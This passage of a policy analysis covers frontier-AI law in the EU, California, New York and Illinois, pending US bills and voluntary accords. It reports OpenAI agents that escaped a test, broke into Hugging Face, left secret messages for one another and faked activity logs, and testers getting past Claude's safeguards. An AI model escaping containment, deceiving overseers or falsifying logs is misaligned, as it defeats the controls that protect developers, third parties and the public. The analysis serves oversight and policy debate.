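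Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI's main projection had the largest training run growing 4.6-fold each year. Over time, a fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses more that have the abilities legislators were worried about. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

Europe already has the first problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A model trained with that much compute would still be over the threshold, although today's best models are far ahead of GPT-4. Epoch AI gives the same estimate for Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral. This may help explain why France has joined Germany in pushing to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms, a push that Bertuzzi (2025) reported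 for MLex. Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one that can do many of the same things, is a more direct way to stay under a compute threshold. The first training run may take 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the second only a small fraction of that. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The law signed in December 2025 still covered smaller models with similar capabilities if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The March 2026 amendment dropped this provision to match California's law. A large developer that distills its own model will at least already be dealing with the state, but a rival that distills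 the model by collecting its answers may have no duties at all.

Compute can now also add to a model's abilities after training, when the model is in use. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more computation. For this reason, Epoch AI could not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. None of the five laws counts computation at the time of use, so a model's legal status stays the same even if a customer runs it with a hundred times more computation.

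These laws mostly exclude narrow models, however much compute they use. The three states define a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The drug-design system that produced candidate chemical weapons in 2022 would not meet that definition. It would probably not meet the compute threshold either, since Epoch AI found no biology model above even 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the states did not copy it.

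Finally, outsiders cannot easily check how much compute a developer used to train a model. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model had met South Korea's 10^26 standard. But Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, released seven months earlier, had used more than four times that amount.

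California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

### Testing capabilities or regulating companies instead

Laws could instead classify models by testing what they can do. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric, although it accepts that compute could provide legal certainty for now. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls South Korea's compute threshold blunt and prefers oversight based on performance. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would detect that ability in a distilled model as easily as in a large one.

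But a company cannot know a model's test results before training it, and a poor test may miss an ability that users later discover. Developers would often run the tests themselves, and they would benefit from low scores. Regulators also cannot examine every model, so compute is still useful for deciding which ones must be tested. A law could require tests above a fairly low compute threshold, reserve the heavier duties for models that show dangerous abilities, and let regulators add smaller models when there is evidence that they are dangerous.

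The EU has most of the legal powers it needs for this, because Article 51 refers to capabilities and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold itself without a new vote on the whole Act. It has been slow to use these powers. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

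Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead to cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research. The law would apply to all of a covered company's models, including distilled ones and those it never releases, and a rich laboratory without customers could not avoid the law by having little revenue. A small biology company could still fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, also ties duties to the developer's size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. This approach is probably better than a compute test for dangers that only very large developers can create, but it does little about dangerous tools that are cheap to build.

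By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but does well on the third only if developers disclose more than many do now. The department can only make recommendations, so any change to the 10^26 threshold would need a new law.

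## What developers of the most capable models must do

A company whose model exceeds the compute thresholds has to write down how it will prevent a catastrophe and tell officials when something goes wrong. The EU's duties and California's SB 53 already apply, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, as drug laws do for new drugs. California's legislature once passed a stricter bill.

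### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills. SB 1047 would have made frontier developers determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and maintain a "kill switch" to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The bill would also have required extensive testing before release and given companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical."

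Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models," which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Opponents also feared that the bill would make California less competitive in AI.

Newsom's stated objection is hard to reconcile with the bill he signed a year later, because SB 53 also covers only the largest models and its findings refer to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The worry about competitiveness explains the changes better. Wiener dropped the kill switch, the compulsory audits and the prescribed tests, and gave companies 15 days instead of three to report an incident.

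Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, though no agency or court ever had to interpret the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argues more modestly that California could by now have been setting up mandatory audits. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna wants federal regulation instead. Newsom has since moved partway back toward the vetoed bill with an executive order that calls for research into a kill switch for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

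### Publishing a safety framework

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what it then does about the danger, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The company must post the framework on its website, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

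Developers must also issue a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release. Those with less than $500 million in revenue only need to give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

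A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries are confidential and normally due every three months. They matter because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Large developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties seems to face no fine under the law.

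New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with their addresses, a contact person and their owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only those who own at least half, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The attorney general enforces the law, and injured people cannot sue under it, as IRMI notes. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules for frontier developers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That power could matter more than anything now in the statute, because the office could make the duties more specific without waiting for the legislature.

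In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's summary, Article 55 of the AI Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. The European Commission reports that most relevant developers have signed.

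Under the code, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It gives the public only summaries, and only where they help to assess or reduce the risks. California requires more disclosure to the public but less to regulators.

European penalties are also far larger. For a large company, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for unlabelled AI content, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

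### Testing and securing the model

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test. The framework must also cover how the developer uses outside testers, but a company could in principle write that it rarely uses them. It must explain how the developer keeps unreleased model weights from being stolen or altered, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

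The EU's code is more specific, naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The three American states have no direct counterpart to the last. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, told reporters that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test the models and keep monitoring them after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission has sent companies guidance on how to run an outside evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen admitted that such evaluations are getting harder as the models improve, and that they take time and scarce expertise.

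### Reporting an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

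Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that one of its frontier models escaped from a test, broke into a hospital's network and delayed an operation, and that the patient died. Staff have already shut the model down. The developer sells the model in both states and the EU.

| Law | Who gets the report | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
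| EU code of practice | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cyberattack | Saturday, March 6 |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday, March 16 |

If the model were still running and might kill someone else, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2, to alert the police or another suitable authority. California and New York both have this 24-hour rule; *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes New York's.

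The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay," and the code sets specific deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or fundamental rights. The hospital's developer would have had until March 11 if the patient had died without any cyberattack. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

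The two states require the report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A company could comply in a paragraph. The EU code also calls for the chain of events and an analysis of the cause.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an annual summary without company names starting January 1, 2027, and New York will do the same a year later. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies are covered, so a summary that really protects their identities may contain little information.

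### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

The first large incident after SB 53 took effect fell outside the law's reporting requirement. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that OpenAI's break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

That left the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion may not apply, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was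 deception outside a test meant to produce it. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has not publicly revisited the question.

New York's shorter deadline would not have changed the result, because the state's law puts the same condition about catastrophic risk in its definition of deception. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches is broader and does not require a death. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers did not always know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline does not help when the company has not noticed the incident, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

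OpenAI now wants SB 53 to cover such cases. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would fix the most obvious gap, and the proposal is notable because OpenAI fought SB 1047.

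### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken its own rules. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter.

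If the employee sues, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. She can recover her legal fees if she wins.

A weakness of California's AI whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," which leaves out most of the people who build the models. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic before he resigned in September, would probably not have qualified. He also made his warning public, and the public is not on the list of permitted recipients. California's general whistleblower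 law still protects other employees who report violations of law, but it may not help someone who sees a serious danger that breaks no law. In Europe, the AI Office has a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). It requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

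OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for making audits compulsory. The company voluntarily gave METR and Redwood Research access, and much of what outsiders know comes from their report. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A legally required auditor could more easily refuse such terms, provided that the law also granted a right to the records.

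### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information, get access to a model and test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission still says it prefers to start with informal talks with developers and use these powers when talks are not enough.

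Within weeks, the AI Office used its power to demand information. It sent questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 other companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in dealings with the AI Office, dates the requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal site Mondaq gives August 29, which cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. The Commission confirmed the requests again on September 1 without naming the companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

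The safety questions covered outside testing and monitoring after release. A developer that ignores such a request, or answers it misleadingly, risks the full fine of 3% of turnover. The companies answered, and on November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. The next step would be a formal investigation, but by early November the Commission had not announced one or fined anyone under these rules.

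A shortage of staff may limit how well the EU AI Office can supervise these models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Testing ten frontier models takes much more work than reading ten companies' answers, which an office of almost any size could manage.

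### Enforcement in California

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's framework required. Altman had described the model as the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research.

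OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy," the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this one lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous." It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case followed. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

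After the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. On November 16, four days after the nonprofits sued five AI companies, California sued OpenAI. Bonta said the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

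The state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of these as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalties would come to about $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count far more violations if it also found that OpenAI had misled the public, but the court orders are probably a larger threat to the company than the penalties.

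OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Companies that write their own standards

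Critics of SB 53 usually say that it lets companies write the rules the state judges them by. The bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, so a company could keep its commitments by promising little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

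SB 53 also allows a company to weaken or drop its promises later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models reached certain danger levels.

Supporters of the law can reply that a company that broke a promise used to risk only bad publicity, and can now be sued. They are right, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows both the value and the limits of this change. The Midas Project's complaint would have been a quarrel about a corporate policy document without SB 53, but the law meant that OpenAI had to explain in public why its conduct was legal. Its explanation still depended on its own reading of an ambiguous sentence it had written, and on a capability it could not measure directly.

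The threat of a fine works for promises that an outsider can check, such as a promise to have a specific kind of test done before release, but not well for those that depend on the company's judgment. It also gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments, which are harder to break. SB 53 discourages this only slightly, by forbidding false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made reasonably and in good faith.

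The objection has less force in Europe. Companies there write their own frameworks too, but the code tells signatories which four risks to assess, and the AI Office can test a model itself if it doubts a company's assessment. Illinois's auditors may catch companies that violate their own frameworks, but if that is all they check, they will pass a company whose framework requires almost nothing. New York's new office could avoid that problem by setting minimum requirements, if its rulemaking power extends that far.

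## Voluntary pledges, government testing and the power to stop a model

Under the laws on safety frameworks, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Governments have tried to influence that decision by collecting promises from companies and testing their models with permission. The EU can also order a developer to withdraw a model, and several bills in Congress would give American officials a similar power.

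### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made several promises to the Biden administration. They would let outsiders test their most capable models before release, guard the weights against theft, share information about dangers with governments and one another, and develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content. They also promised to research bias and privacy, so the pledges covered present harms as well as catastrophic risks. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

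The commitments had no penalties, and nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking them. The vaguer promises were also hard to break, because a company that had agreed to develop a watermark could say for years that it was still developing one. Two years after the commitments, many popular image generators still marked their output poorly, though some of them came from companies that had not made any commitments.

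### President Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 turned part of this list into a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. Officials could read the results but had no power under the order to stop training or release. The order also directed agencies to address discrimination by AI systems and to write guidance on labelling AI content.

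President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He soon told officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. Because it rested on an executive order rather than a statute, Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

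After the Hugging Face break-in, Trump also turned to voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers today's frontier models, despite its name. Trump had told federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

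The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
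- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer covers break-ins like OpenAI's, which didn't have to be reported under SB 53 because nobody was hurt. But the Accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor may see, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research.

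*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA, lists the dates the White House announced on December 3 for carrying out the promises. The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but not how much the auditor found. A company that misses a deadline risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a complaint to the FTC that its public promise was deceptive.

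The four layers don't mention watermarks, bias or privacy, all of which were on the 2023 list. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times. The Accord's text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February.

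### What the AI institutes can test

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Technical staff at both institutes test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, how well it works without supervision and how easily users can get around its safeguards.

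Companies give the institutes access to their models voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute is a regulator, and neither can demand access to a model or block its release.

In 2024, for example, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks. The institutes published this result about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Competing models had the same weakness, so the finding was not a strong reason to hold this one back. But even if the testers had found something much worse, Anthropic would still have decided whether to release the model.

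In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its work therefore still covered some present harms, since fraud and abuse images are among the best documented. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. A draft bill described in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, would establish the center in law, but the center's standards would still be voluntary.

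Washington went further on June 2, 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary process for examining frontier models before their release. Klare sees this order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn toward more caution. The details of the process are confidential. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met with the main companies in August to clear up confusion about the process, but smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the framework, which gives the government priority access to models.

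Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a company could train a model to pass them. It is harder to justify secrecy about which models the process covers or how long a review takes, because a small company needs to know both before it plans a release.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Their pledge was probably the most influential of the voluntary ones, since California, New York and Illinois later made safety frameworks compulsory. The governments at Seoul also made innovation and inclusion goals alongside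 safety.

Safety was no longer the main subject at the Paris summit in February 2025, which France called the AI Action Summit and used to promote investment. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety," and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India's AI Impact Summit a year later concentrated on economic development and wider access to the technology.

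This is partly because more countries were taking part, and most have no frontier developer to regulate. For them, a lack of computers and trained people is a more immediate problem than a dangerous model built in California. In more than 1,500 written submissions before one international session in the summer of 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The summits' focus thus shifted from catastrophic risk mostly to economic growth, rather than to deepfakes or biased hiring tools.

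### Who could stop a model

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the EU the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also demand safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern." The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. The power covers the European market, so it would not stop a company from training a model in California or using one internally there.

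No American official has an equivalent power, and the proposals in Congress differ on who should get it and when.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | How a company can object | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | EU courts | Enforceable since August 2 |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Hearing within the department, then federal court in Washington | In House committee |
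| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Introduced in the House |
| Warner's Senate bills | Planned release of a frontier model | July bill gives access to the National Security Agency, with no veto | July bill allows seven days to comply before enforcement | September bill blocked by a Republican objection |
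| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Failure to show reasonable care | Commerce Secretary, under one idea | Not settled | No agreed bill |
| Sanders and Casar ban | Any work on superintelligence | Congress, then a new regulator | Defense in a criminal trial | Proposed |

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

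### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed of these bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It reached the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill copies much of California's law, including the 10^26 threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

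The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. If she served a provisional order on March 1, 2027, the company would have until March 11 to request a hearing, at which she would have to justify the order. If the company asked on the last day, she would have to decide by April 10. The provisional order would expire by April 15, but on April 10 she could replace it with a final order lasting until July 9. She could renew the final order for 90 days at a time if she made a new finding each time.

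Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, which would close the distillation gap in the state laws.

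The bill's trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of the listed disasters. Under a literal reading, the chance has to exist now but the disaster could be years away, so the trigger is looser than "imminent" suggests. A court might read the word more strictly, but it would be better for Congress to say which reading it intends.

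The emergency section would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on this ground in any other way. Companies worried about improvised White House orders might welcome that limit.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most expensive systems. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, said that no law now guarantees that companies can do this.

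The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown, or a milder step such as suspending some users, after any of four kinds of incident: concealment from a monitoring system, interference with a lawful shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If she did not answer within five days, the petition would fail, but the company could still go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

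These damage thresholds are far below the FRONTIER Act's, and some incidents would count even if they hurt no one. But the Secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they had reached the open internet, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that they were. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why the bill doesn't clearly cover it.

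A kill switch also works only on computers the company controls. Turning off the company's servers will not stop a model whose weights the company has published, or agents that have copied themselves to hijacked machines.

### The Senate proposals

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in July by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Unlike the other bills, it defines frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead of by compute or cost, and a new board would work out how to test for those capabilities. A developer that refused access would pay at least $100,000 a day, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

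In September Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). It lengthened the period of access to 45 days. A Republican objection blocked the bill, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

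Access before release would help officials prepare for a model that is good at finding security holes, but it would not help with dangers that arise before that access begins. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the OpenAI model that escaped had not yet been released. It might have escaped well before any 45-day period began.

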